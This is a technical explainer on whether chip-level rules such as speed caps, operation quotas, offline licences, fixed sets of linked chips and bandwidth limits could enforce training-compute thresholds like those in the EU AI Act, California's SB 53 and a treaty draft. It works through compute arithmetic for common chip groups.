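# Approximating a frontier training-compute threshold with rules each chip can enforce

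## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and what can one chip know about it?

A training-compute threshold is a figure, set in a law or treaty, for the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Models above the threshold are subject to extra duties, and the strictest proposal would ban training them. Training adjusts a model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second.

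Lawmakers count training operations as a proxy for how dangerous the finished model will be, which they cannot measure directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather limit training by the abilities of the resulting system. They use operations instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, while operations are fairly easy to define and measure. The relationship between operations and abilities changes as algorithms and data improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

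Large training runs use accelerators (AI chips), which are processors for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. A frontier run uses thousands of them for weeks or months, and the threshold applies to the total computation they perform. Normally, someone has to calculate that total from reports or shared counters, a step called aggregation. The alternative is to give each chip a rule it can enforce on its own, and to choose the rules so that the total stays near or below the threshold without anyone calculating it.

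### How the total comes about

The total is a product of four factors:

C = N × P × u × t

A training run uses N × P × u × t FLOP, where N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves) and t is the running time in seconds. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and 50% is a common round figure for utilisation. At those values, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would perform 10,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.5 × 7.8×10^6, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. One of those chips alone would need about 6,400 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the same rate.

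*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems and found that the first two factors, the number of chips in the leading machines and the speed of each chip, both grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Because chips are getting faster, a fixed threshold corresponds to fewer of them every year, which matters for any rule that limits how many chips may join together.

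*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls multiplying the four factors the hardware-based method. Its alternative, the parameter-based method, estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. For an ordinary dense language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or word fragment) of training text, so 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give about 9×10^24 FLOP. The estimate is harder to make for more complex architectures. A developer has the information for both methods and can check one against the other, but a single chip has access to only a fragment of what either method requires.

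### The thresholds and their status

| Instrument | Threshold | What happens above it | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
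| Scher and colleagues' treaty draft | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | Prohibition | Proposal |

The European figure is a presumption that a company may contest, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). It covers cumulative training compute, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Commission guidelines (2025). California counts compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California's heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the definitions are due to be updated annually.

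Only the treaty draft prohibits training above the threshold. It would also require approval and monitoring for runs above a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A reporting law can tolerate an occasional unreported run, which the regulator may learn of later, but a prohibition, or a chip-level substitute for one, has to work while the run is still going on. Rules built into the hardware would be most useful for this.

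The definition of an operation also varies. The executive order and the Californian law count integer or floating-point operations, with no adjustment for the number format. Under the treaty draft, developers would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to a lower-precision format would not shrink the count. A chip that enforces a limit would need one of these conventions built into it. H100s and similar chips run about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the choice can change a run's count by a factor of two.

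### The test for clusters

Executive Order 14110 had a second test, which applied to machines instead of models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, draws the same distinction, treating a compute threshold as either a total in FLOP or a processing speed in FLOP/s. A regulator can check a machine's speed before any training begins.

Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required owners to report a computing cluster if it met three conditions. Its machines had to be in a single datacentre, be connected directly or through a chain of links of over 100 Gbit/s, and have a combined theoretical maximum speed for AI training of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s.

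The literature gives the network figure as both 100 and 300 Gbit/s because the order used the first and a later proposal used the second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the order, which raised the condition to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement of a single datacentre (Federal Register, 2024; Mayer Brown, 2024). The higher speed would exempt slower clusters, while dropping the site requirement would bring in machines with fast links between buildings or cities. The Bureau added that a multiply-accumulate step (multiply two numbers, add a third) counts as two operations, and that a chip's computing speed should exclude "sparsity", the higher rating that chips reach by skipping zeros. Trump later revoked the order on which the proposal rested.

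No current law in the table has a link-speed test of this kind, but the treaty draft has a similar one. One of its criteria for treating separate machines as a single cluster is a network between them faster than 25 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues chose that figure because it is faster than internet connections outside datacentres. The 300 Gbit/s figure is twelve times as high, and none of the three texts derives its figure from how much communication training needs.

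### Where actual runs stand

There are few public estimates of training compute. Scher and colleagues, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that two 2025 models, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4×10^24 FLOP and 5×10^24 FLOP respectively. Both figures are above the treaty draft's ceiling and below the European threshold. Scher and colleagues describe the models as near-frontier, so they are poor guides to the largest runs of 2025, let alone those of 2026. There seem to be no confident public estimates for the flagship models of 2026, and outsiders can only guess which of them have passed 10^26 FLOP.

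Hardware capacity is easier to establish. In March 2025 the leading known system was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips, and Pilz and colleagues put its peak at 2×10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the figure in the cluster test. At 50% utilisation it could pass the treaty draft's ceiling in under three hours, the European threshold in 28 hours and the Californian threshold in less than twelve days, though a machine of this size may spend much of its time on other work. As recently as September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

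### How training divides over many chips

Any rule about the links between chips depends on what the chips send one another. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, a backward pass computes how each parameter should change (the gradient), and an update applies the changes. Engineers divide this work among chips in three main ways, which they combine in large runs.

In data parallelism, each chip or set of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same update. The data each copy has to exchange per step is about as large as the model, regardless of how many tokens the copy has processed. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes per number, that is about 200 gigabytes per step.

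Pipeline parallelism puts the model's first few layers on one chip, the next few on a second chip, and so on. In the forward pass, each chip sends its intermediate results (activations) to the next chip, and in the backward pass the corresponding gradients travel the other way. If the model represents each token by 10,000 two-byte numbers, 20 kilobytes per token travel in each direction between neighboring chips, or 20 gigabytes each way for a million tokens.

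Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrices within each layer. Each chip has only a slice of a layer's result, so the chips typically have to combine their slices twice per layer in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. With 100 layers, the same million tokens produce around 4 terabytes of traffic in the forward pass alone. The exchanges are also frequent, and the chips sit idle while they wait. Engineers therefore confine tensor parallelism to a group (or pod), a set of accelerators with very fast links to one another, and use the other two methods across the slower network outside.

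These figures are rough and depend on the model and the batch size, but the ordering is fairly reliable. As links get slower, tensor parallelism suffers first and most. Data parallelism tolerates slow links best, because the traffic per step does not grow with the amount of text processed, and each copy of the model can do more work between exchanges. Much of what follows depends on how long developers can make that interval.

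### What a single chip can record

A chip can measure its own operations, running time and memory contents. It can also count its active links and the bytes that pass over each. If the maker has given every chip a secret cryptographic key, a chip can require the device at the other end of a fast link to prove its identity before the link opens, and can record which devices it has worked with. Much of this requires security hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary features.

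A chip cannot determine a run's total compute from its own operation count. Each H100 in the 90-day example performs about 3.8×10^21 operations, and its counter shows the same value whether the run uses 100 chips or 100,000. The total is 3.8×10^23 operations with 100 chips, which is below every general threshold in the table, and 3.8×10^26 with 100,000, which is above all of them.

A chip also has no record of the earlier training of the model it is working on. Weights loaded from storage may be fresh random numbers or the product of 10^25 earlier operations on other machines, and California's count includes those earlier operations. Europe's guidelines go further when determining whether a model is general-purpose. If a developer makes a smaller model from a larger one, the guidelines also count the compute used to make the larger one.

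Authentication with a valid key identifies the device a chip is connected to, but not who owns or rents that device. It also doesn't identify devices further along the chain, although the executive order's transitive test was based on these chains. Two groups of chips in the same building may be training unrelated models, or they may be training data-parallel copies of one model and averaging their gradients over the ordinary network. From inside either group, the volume of traffic between them can be measured, but its purpose can't be reliably identified.

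Shavit's own scheme relies on evidence from outside the chip. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would then collect logs from a random sample of chips and match the snapshots against the developer's records of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. They could work out the total compute only by combining snapshots from many chips with these records, which no chip holds. Among later proposals, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds network taps, whistleblower programmes and analog sensors for compute accounting. These methods may work, but they require inspectors, access and considerable cooperation between parties who may not trust each other.

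Local rules would avoid some of that. Three of the four factors in the product (speed, utilisation and time) are properties of one chip, and a per-chip cap could limit them directly. The number of chips is not a property of one chip, but a chip can block fast links to any chip outside a fixed set that an authority has approved in advance. Scher and colleagues use a related idea when they limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, reasoning that a run above the threshold would then take infeasibly long.

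That reasoning holds for a cluster on its own. No chip can count how many groups contribute to a run, and its only evidence of the others is the traffic that enters and leaves its own group. Can limits on a chip's own work and links, which are all it can observe, bound the run's total compute?

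## Which rules can a chip enforce by itself?

A rule can run entirely on a chip and still depend on people elsewhere. A chip that stops working without a fresh licence needs someone to issue that licence, while a top speed locked by the maker needs no further action from anyone. Local rules that replace aggregation are meant to avoid some of the administration and mutual trust it requires, but each later contact with an authority brings some of that back. Four of the six rules in the table need no routine contact after the chip leaves the factory.

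| Rule | What the chip checks | What happens at the limit | What the maker installs | Contact with an authority after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on speed | Nothing, if the limit is physical | The chip runs no faster | The maximum speed | None |
| Cap on lifetime operations | A running count of its work | The chip stops for good | The permitted total | None |
| Renewable licence | The same count, against a signed allowance | The chip stops or slows until a new licence arrives | A device number and the authority's public key | At every renewal |
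| Fixed set | The identity of the device on each fast link | The link stays closed | A secret key and the list of members | None, unless a member needs replacing |
| Adjustable cap | The identity and number of linked chips | Surplus links close | A secret key and the authority's public key | Whenever the cap changes |
| Cap on inter-group bandwidth | Bytes per second leaving the group | Data waits | The maximum rate | None |

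All six assume that the chip's owner cannot alter it, even though the owner has a reason to try. In designs for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a separate processor checks the AI chip's work against rules that authorised parties can update, such as limits on the type and size of a computation. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of the idea, requires that any practicable way of bypassing the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, permanently disable the device.

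### Limits on a chip's own work

A cap on speed is the easiest rule to build. The maker permanently disables some of the chip's arithmetic units or locks its clock rate. But the cap doesn't limit how long the chip runs or how many chips run together. A chip held to 10^14 FLOP/s, about a tenth of an H100's peak, could still perform 3×10^21 operations in a year, and it could run for another year or alongside ten thousand others.

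A cap on lifetime operations limits a chip's total computation, however long it runs. The chip keeps a count that can only go up, in memory that survives a loss of power, and shuts down when the count reaches a preset limit. N chips capped at Q operations each can therefore perform at most N × Q operations in total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, describes a proposal of roughly this kind from Ramiah and colleagues.

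A lifetime quota is also very wasteful. To keep 1,000 chips from exceeding the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, Q would have to be 10^21 per chip. An H100 running at half its peak speed would reach that in 23 days and then be permanently unusable. Answering users' questions or simulating the weather would also count toward the quota, because a multiplication looks much the same in every program.

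Offline licensing makes the counter refillable, using licences that the chip can check without a network connection. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) presents a design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a 2024 workshop, describes how the parts fit together.

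A licence is a short digital document that names one chip by its device number, carries a serial number and states an amount of work. The regulator signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner cannot change, and before accepting a licence it checks that:

- the signature is valid;
- the device number is its own, so that one licence cannot serve many chips;
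- the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, so that the same licence cannot serve twice.

The chip then adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. There is no agreement on what the meter should count. O'Gara and colleagues list candidates from electricity to bytes moved through memory, and report that Petrie favours clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. A chip can also perform only so many operations per cycle, so multiplying the cycle allowance by that maximum gives a ceiling on compute, however efficiently the software runs. Cycles that the chip spends waiting for data still use up the allowance, though.

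Smaller allowances give tighter control but require more licences. With 10^20 FLOP per licence, an H100 running at half its peak speed would need a new one every 56 hours, and the owner of 100,000 H100s would have to install about 43,000 a day. Software can do this, but if the issuing office refused or delayed new licences, the datacentre would stop within days.

Licensing also involves some aggregation, in effect before the chips do any work. The issuer has a record of every licence it has granted to each customer, and the sum of those allowances is an upper limit on how much computation the customer's chips can have done.

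### What a chip does when its allowance runs out

Ansari reports that the RAND Corporation's version of offline licensing would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Ansari, like O'Gara and colleagues, cites Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Customers paid under that scheme to unlock features of Intel's server processors, but Intel is discontinuing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

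NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a graphics processor, is another precedent. Without a licence, the processor starts at full capability. After 20 minutes the driver slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing, and after 24 hours CUDA stops working. Paying customers evidently accept this staged degradation. But the enforcement is in software, and the customers risk losing a contract, so the scheme is weak evidence about whether staged degradation would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

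The bound depends on how much the chip slows down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani tested controls that act while a chip is running. They had a different purpose, which was to slow down an AI system that misbehaves without slowing the chip the rest of the time. They simulated an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and restricted its memory system instead of its arithmetic units.

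They settled on four controls. Three change the size, the delay and the data return rate of the L2 cache, a store of data shared by the whole chip. The fourth limits how many banks of shared memory the chip's cores can read at once. At the deepest setting, speed fell by up to 80%, but the effect depended heavily on the workload. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of reading a prompt by 80% and of writing an answer by only 3%. Lengthening the cache's delay eightfold cut reading speed by 3% and writing speed by 80%.

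Even the control that needs the most hardware would add only roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements. Once Ma and Forzani applied a cut, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error).

Throttling is a promising but unproven way to enforce a compute threshold. Ma and Forzani simulated answering queries, not training. Training, like prompt-reading, consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so the controls that slowed prompt-reading may also slow training, but a simulation of one older chip isn't enough to establish that. A run slowed by 80% can also still reach the same compute total in five times as long, and one slowed to RAND's 1% of full speed can reach it in a hundred times as long. The throttle also needs an external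 trigger. Ma and Forzani require the chip to verify the trigger cryptographically but leave the rest to other researchers. An expired allowance could serve as the trigger.

### The fixed set

The idea of a closed group of chips began in export policy. According to Ansari, the Bureau of Industry and Security raised it in a request for comment, with a limit of 1 GB/s on communication outside a pre-authorised pod. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed the proposal. O'Gara and colleagues trace the concept of the "fixed set" to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND published the same month.

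That August, the interim FlexHEG report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), discussed encrypted links as a way to control how many GPUs may join together. O'Gara and colleagues then combined the two ideas in one scheme. Kulp and Petrie both co-authored that paper, so the agreement between these papers comes from a small group developing one idea and provides little independent confirmation.

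O'Gara and colleagues leave the cryptographic details open. A conventional design would work roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into each chip and records the matching public key.
2. When the maker assembles a group, it writes the public keys of all the members into each member's permanent memory and locks that memory.
3. When a fast link starts up, each chip sends the other a random number. The other chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the first chip checks the signature and looks for the key on its list.
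4. If both checks succeed, the two chips agree on a temporary encryption key and use it for everything they send over the link. If either fails, the link stays closed.

Authentication alone would only establish which device was at the other end when the link opened. Encryption extends the check to every later message, because a device without the temporary key cannot read the traffic or insert its own. O'Gara and colleagues mention repeating the authentication challenge at random moments as a substitute for encryption on chips that lack fast encryption hardware, but they expect this to be less secure. They also want a chip to disable itself if it detects altered firmware or an extra chip in its pod.

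Because all members hold the same list, no chain of fast links can lead out of the group, however the owner arranges the cables. This requires no record of what the group is computing. The owner needs no further permission, and no foreign government can switch the group off. Ansari regards the possibility of a foreign shutdown as the main objection to remote disablement, since whoever holds the switch gains leverage over every country that depends on the chips. Petrie and his colleagues have proposed requiring approval from all or most of a set of governments, which would spread that power but not remove it.

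The drawback is that the authority could not shrink groups it had already approved, even if better algorithms made 10^24 FLOP as dangerous as 10^25 FLOP is now.

### The adjustable cap

An adjustable cap replaces the list with a limit on the number of partners, and only the authority can change that limit. Each chip authenticates its partners in the same way, counts them and compares the count with the limit. A cloud company approved for large runs might have a higher limit than a new customer. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that check the limit periodically and close links if it has been lowered.

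If the count covers only direct partners, a limit of six would not limit the size of the cluster, because each chip in a three-dimensional grid has at most six neighbours, however large the grid is. Google has built its TPU systems on grids of this kind. To limit cluster size, the count would also have to include chips reachable through others, which no chip can observe directly.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting the size of a cluster by controlling which chips receive the keys that decrypt its traffic. Suppose the authority issues each group key to at most n chips, and each chip can hold only one group key at a time. Any chips joined by a chain of fast links must then all hold the same key, so there are at most n of them. But someone must issue keys whenever a group forms, so the chips can't enforce this rule by themselves.

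Lowering a cap is also harder than raising one. An owner approved for a bigger cluster will install the order that permits it, but he has no reason to install an order that reduces the limit, and a chip without a network connection will never receive one. For lowering to work, permission has to expire unless the authority renews it, which makes the adjustable cap a renewable licence for links. O'Gara and colleagues list secure remote adjustment among their open questions, in particular whether it can avoid creating a weakness that moderately resourced owners could exploit.

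### The cap on traffic between groups

Even a closed group has to load data, save its work and send out results, so neither a fixed set nor an adjustable cap can forbid outside traffic. Both require a second rule that limits how fast that traffic moves. The chip counts the bytes that pass through each port leading out of its group, and holds data back once the count reaches the limit for that interval. Chip designers know how to build such rate limiters, and one of Ma and Forzani's four controls is a rate limiter on the cache.

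The cap has to cover every route by which data can leave. A rule that covers only NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated link between GPUs, would leave open an accelerator's PCIe connection to the server's main processor. The cap also has to specify whether it applies to a chip or to a group. If the 1 GB/s in the American proposal applies to each chip, a group of 256 could exchange up to 256 GB/s with hardware outside the group. The right figure depends on how much communication training needs, and Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training and still permit ordinary scientific computing.

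### Where the check can sit

Datacentres already run management software that tracks in detail which machines are connected. If the owner cooperates, this software is the easiest place to put a limit, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could secure it against an owner who doesn't. Suppliers and network layouts also vary too much for one tool to cover them all.

A network switch is harder to alter than software, but it receives information only about the devices plugged into it. It may also carry traffic that has nothing to do with AI. A switch-based rule works only if the accelerators will not communicate through any other switch, and the chips must enforce that restriction.

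Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting the check on the network card, which connects an accelerator to the wider datacentre network and so is well placed to cap traffic between groups. Recent cards have programmable processors and encryption hardware and can handle 800 Gbit/s. Some buyers already fit their own, as Amazon is doing in its Nvidia racks. In Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the checking processor, so the inspector need not trust the accelerator's own circuits. However, traffic between GPUs over NVLink normally bypasses the network card, so a check on the card alone could not enforce group membership. The card is also easy to remove unless a protective enclosure or a cryptographic pairing ties it to the accelerator.

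*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) moves the limit off the chip and relies on networking equipment and inspection. A chip cannot enforce this limit by itself, because people have to visit the site and confirm that the equipment is as the agreement requires. However, the limit could cover chips already sold. Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", two steps above limits built into the chips.

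### What engineers would have to build

Ansari's scale has four steps: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. The mechanisms most relevant here fare badly:

- On-chip metering and licence-based off-switches require R&D.
- Licence checks built on existing commercial security features are near-term, but versions that could withstand a determined state require R&D.
- Chip-level limits on networking, which include the fixed set, are speculative.

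Ansari based the ratings on a literature review, chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware. The ratings are best read as a summary of how little anyone has built.

Enforcement circuitry seems to need only a small share of a chip's transistors. Ansari cites a design by Petrie with 10,000 security blocks, each of which has fewer than 40,000 transistors and can halt the part of the chip it guards. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The H100 already has counters for operations and link traffic, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement.

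Encryption hardware is partly in place. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the NVLink ports would probably need the same hardware before several GPUs could work together confidentially. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's early-access version of confidential computing covered a single server. Chipmakers may add NVLink encryption for commercial reasons, since cloud customers want protection for their models and data. That would provide the encryption a fixed set needs, but chipmakers would still have to add the membership list and the cap on outside traffic.

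Chips fail, and a fixed set can't simply admit a replacement. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% fail each year. A group of 256 would lose about 47 chips in four years, so an owner who wanted 256 working chips at the end would need to list about 314 at the start. The authority would have to treat all 314 as usable, which makes the permitted total about 23% higher than the owner needs. The authority could instead sign each replacement, but the set would then lose its main advantage. O'Gara and colleagues leave secure replacement as an open question. They raise a similar question about mixed equipment, since chips from different makers can authenticate one another only if the makers agree on a common protocol and accept each other's keys.

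Researchers disagree about how much tampering the hardware must withstand. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and Aarne accept this standard for verifying past use, but argue that a promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Rules meant to work without inspectors need this second standard, because evidence is useless if nobody looks at it. The second standard is also harder to meet. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the top American rating for tamper resistance, all of them small security processors. An accelerator gives off far more heat than such an enclosure normally has to handle.

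### Chips already sold

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if the chips had certain fairly common security features. Unlike built-in hardware, firmware can be added to chips already in use, but Petrie and Aarne caution that it depends on the protection those chips have and remains open to physical attack. Licensing also requires the most contact after sale of any of the rules. Rules that work without an authority depend most on new hardware.

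New hardware would take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add checking hardware to the leading designs, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones from frontier development. If the makers began now, the new chips would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari reports similar figures from CNAS, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne assume that companies keep adding computing power at the recent rate, and slower growth would lengthen the second period.

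Even these estimates are too optimistic for a fixed threshold. They describe when old chips stop being useful at the frontier, which keeps moving, while a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP stays the same. In 2034, a thousand unmodified H100s would still need only 23 days to pass it.

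## How much compute can one isolated group of chips accumulate?

Suppose that chipmakers had built these rules into every new accelerator, and that no group could exchange anything useful for training with another. Each group would have to do all its training by itself, and its total would have a simple ceiling:

C ≤ n × r × T

Here n is the number of chips in the group, r is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and T is the length of the run in seconds. The ceiling is the earlier product with utilisation set to 1, its highest possible value, so better software cannot make the group exceed it. If each chip also has a lifetime allowance of Q operations, the group's limit is the lower of this ceiling and n × Q.

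An H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s without sparsity, which doubles the figure that NVIDIA advertises. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so one H100 can perform at most 3.1×10^22 FLOP in a year. Sixteen can perform 5×10^23, and 128 can perform 4×10^24. An isolated group of 128 H100s would need 25 years at peak speed to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Real runs are slower than peak speed. Scher and colleagues describe 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers as "realistic but optimistic". At a more cautious 40%, the yearly totals fall to 40% of their peak values and every waiting time is 2.5 times as long, so the 128 H100s would need about 63 years. A guarantee should still assume peak speed, because an owner might find a way to use the chips better, but 40% is a better guide to what owners would actually achieve.

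### Common group sizes and the thresholds

The next table gives the time each group would need at its peak 16-bit speed. Two of the groups are NVIDIA racks of 72 chips joined by NVLink. For the GB200 rack, which uses the Blackwell chip, NVIDIA lists 3.6×10^17 FLOP/s, again with sparsity. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip without sparsity, or 1.8×10^17 for the rack. NVIDIA's figure for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, excludes sparsity. The TPU speeds come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*.

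| Group | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Most FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.6×10^16 | 5.0×10^23 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 128 H100s | 1.3×10^17 | 4.0×10^24 | 91 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 72 Blackwell chips | 1.8×10^17 | 5.7×10^24 | 64 days | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| 72 Rubin chips | 2.9×10^17 | 9.1×10^24 | 40 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |
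| 8,960 TPU v5p chips | 4.1×10^18 | 1.3×10^26 | 2.8 days | 28 days | 281 days |

Isolation works well against the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP for every group except the TPU pod. Only the 16-chip group would take more than a few months to reach the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports thresholds from 10^21, suggested by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Sixteen H100s would pass 10^21 in under 18 hours.

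Limiting chips to "one group" means little until somebody fixes the group's size, as the TPU pod shows. Each v5p chip is less than half as fast as an H100, but Google joins 8,960 of them with fast links as a standard product. At peak speed, the pod would pass the European threshold in a month and the Californian one in a little over nine months. Google Cloud limits a single job to 6,144 chips, and real utilisation would be lower, but 6,144 chips at 40% utilisation would still perform 3.6×10^25 FLOP in a year. A fixed set that accepted the manufacturer's pod as its unit would therefore offer almost no protection.

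Newer pods make this problem worse because they accumulate compute faster. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* rates a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips at 4.25×10^19 FLOP/s, which is enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 27 days. Google's next training pod, the TPU 8t, has 9,600 chips and a speed of 1.21×10^20 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. At that speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than ten days.

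### Two kinds of error

A group limit can fail by allowing a run above the threshold or by blocking work below it. Its tightness is the most compute a group can accumulate under the rules, divided by the threshold. At a tightness of 1, the limit matches the threshold exactly. Above 1, the limit allows prohibited runs, and the further tightness falls below 1, the more work below the threshold the limit blocks.

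In a year, 128 H100s can accumulate 4 times the treaty draft's ceiling, 0.4 times the European threshold and 0.04 times the Californian one. That looks safe for the Californian threshold, but a developer with one such group also could not do a 10^25 run in a year, although Californian law imposes nothing on a run of that size.

A compute threshold limits the total operations in a run, while a limit on group size in effect limits their speed, so each group size matches a given threshold at only one run length. For 10^24 FLOP, the matching size is 130 H100s if the run lasts 90 days, 32 if it lasts a year and about 6 if it lasts five years. A limit of 32 would stop a laboratory from finishing a permitted run of 5×10^23 FLOP in a month, which would take 195 linked H100s. It would also let another owner run 32 chips for three years and perform three times the threshold amount.

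Several proposals limit both computing speed and total compute, which implicitly sets a run length. *How to Catch a GPU* tabulates eight proposals, four of which give figures. In the one it lists under Miotti's name, the prohibitions begin at 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, so a machine at the speed limit would need a little over three years to reach the total. Aguirre's proposal has the same total but permits ten times the speed, which cuts the time to 116 days. Both proposals also set lower limits above which developers would need a licence, and these have the same ratio of total to speed as the prohibitions. Aguirre's speed limit couldn't replace his limit on the total, because a machine running just below the speed limit could exceed the total within four months.

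A lifetime allowance avoids this problem if Q equals the threshold divided by n. For 128 H100s and a threshold of 10^26, Q would be 7.8×10^23 operations per chip. That is 25 years of work at peak speed, so chips would rarely reach the allowance. A threshold of 10^25 would allow two and a half years at peak, or more than six at 40% utilisation, which is probably longer than most owners would keep the chips. A threshold of 10^24 would allow only 91 days at peak. The allowance therefore restricts owners most at low thresholds, where isolation alone does the least to keep a group from reaching the threshold.

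### Faster chips, shorter numbers and longer runs

A limit of 128 chips allows more compute as chips improve. If speeds keep growing at the 1.6-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues measured, 128 chips will do about ten times as much after five years, and a run that takes 25 years on H100s would take 2.4 on the newer chips. The 25-year figure assumes that r stays fixed. A run can also move to newer chips partway through, because its weights can be kept when the chips are replaced. If a group of 128 always had the latest chips, its running total would pass 10^26 after about five and a half years.

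The choice of numerical precision has recently affected chip speed more than general hardware improvement has. NVIDIA rates a Rubin chip at 4×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.75×10^16 in 8-bit and 3.5×10^16 in a 4-bit format for training. A rack of 72 would need 11 years to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit, two and a half years in 8-bit and 15 months in 4-bit. The gain depends on the chip, and the TPU v5p, unlike the H100, is no faster with 8-bit numbers.

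From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 1.6-fold and 8-bit speed 3.5-fold. A chip limit based only on 16-bit speeds would have missed more than half of the improvement. A 4-bit operation probably contributes less to the finished model than a 16-bit one, but the Californian law and the treaty draft do not adjust for this. Published speeds may also not be directly comparable. Google Cloud says the TPU 8t pod has nearly three times the performance of Ironwood's, but doesn't state the number format for Ironwood's figure, so some of the gain may come from using fewer bits per number.

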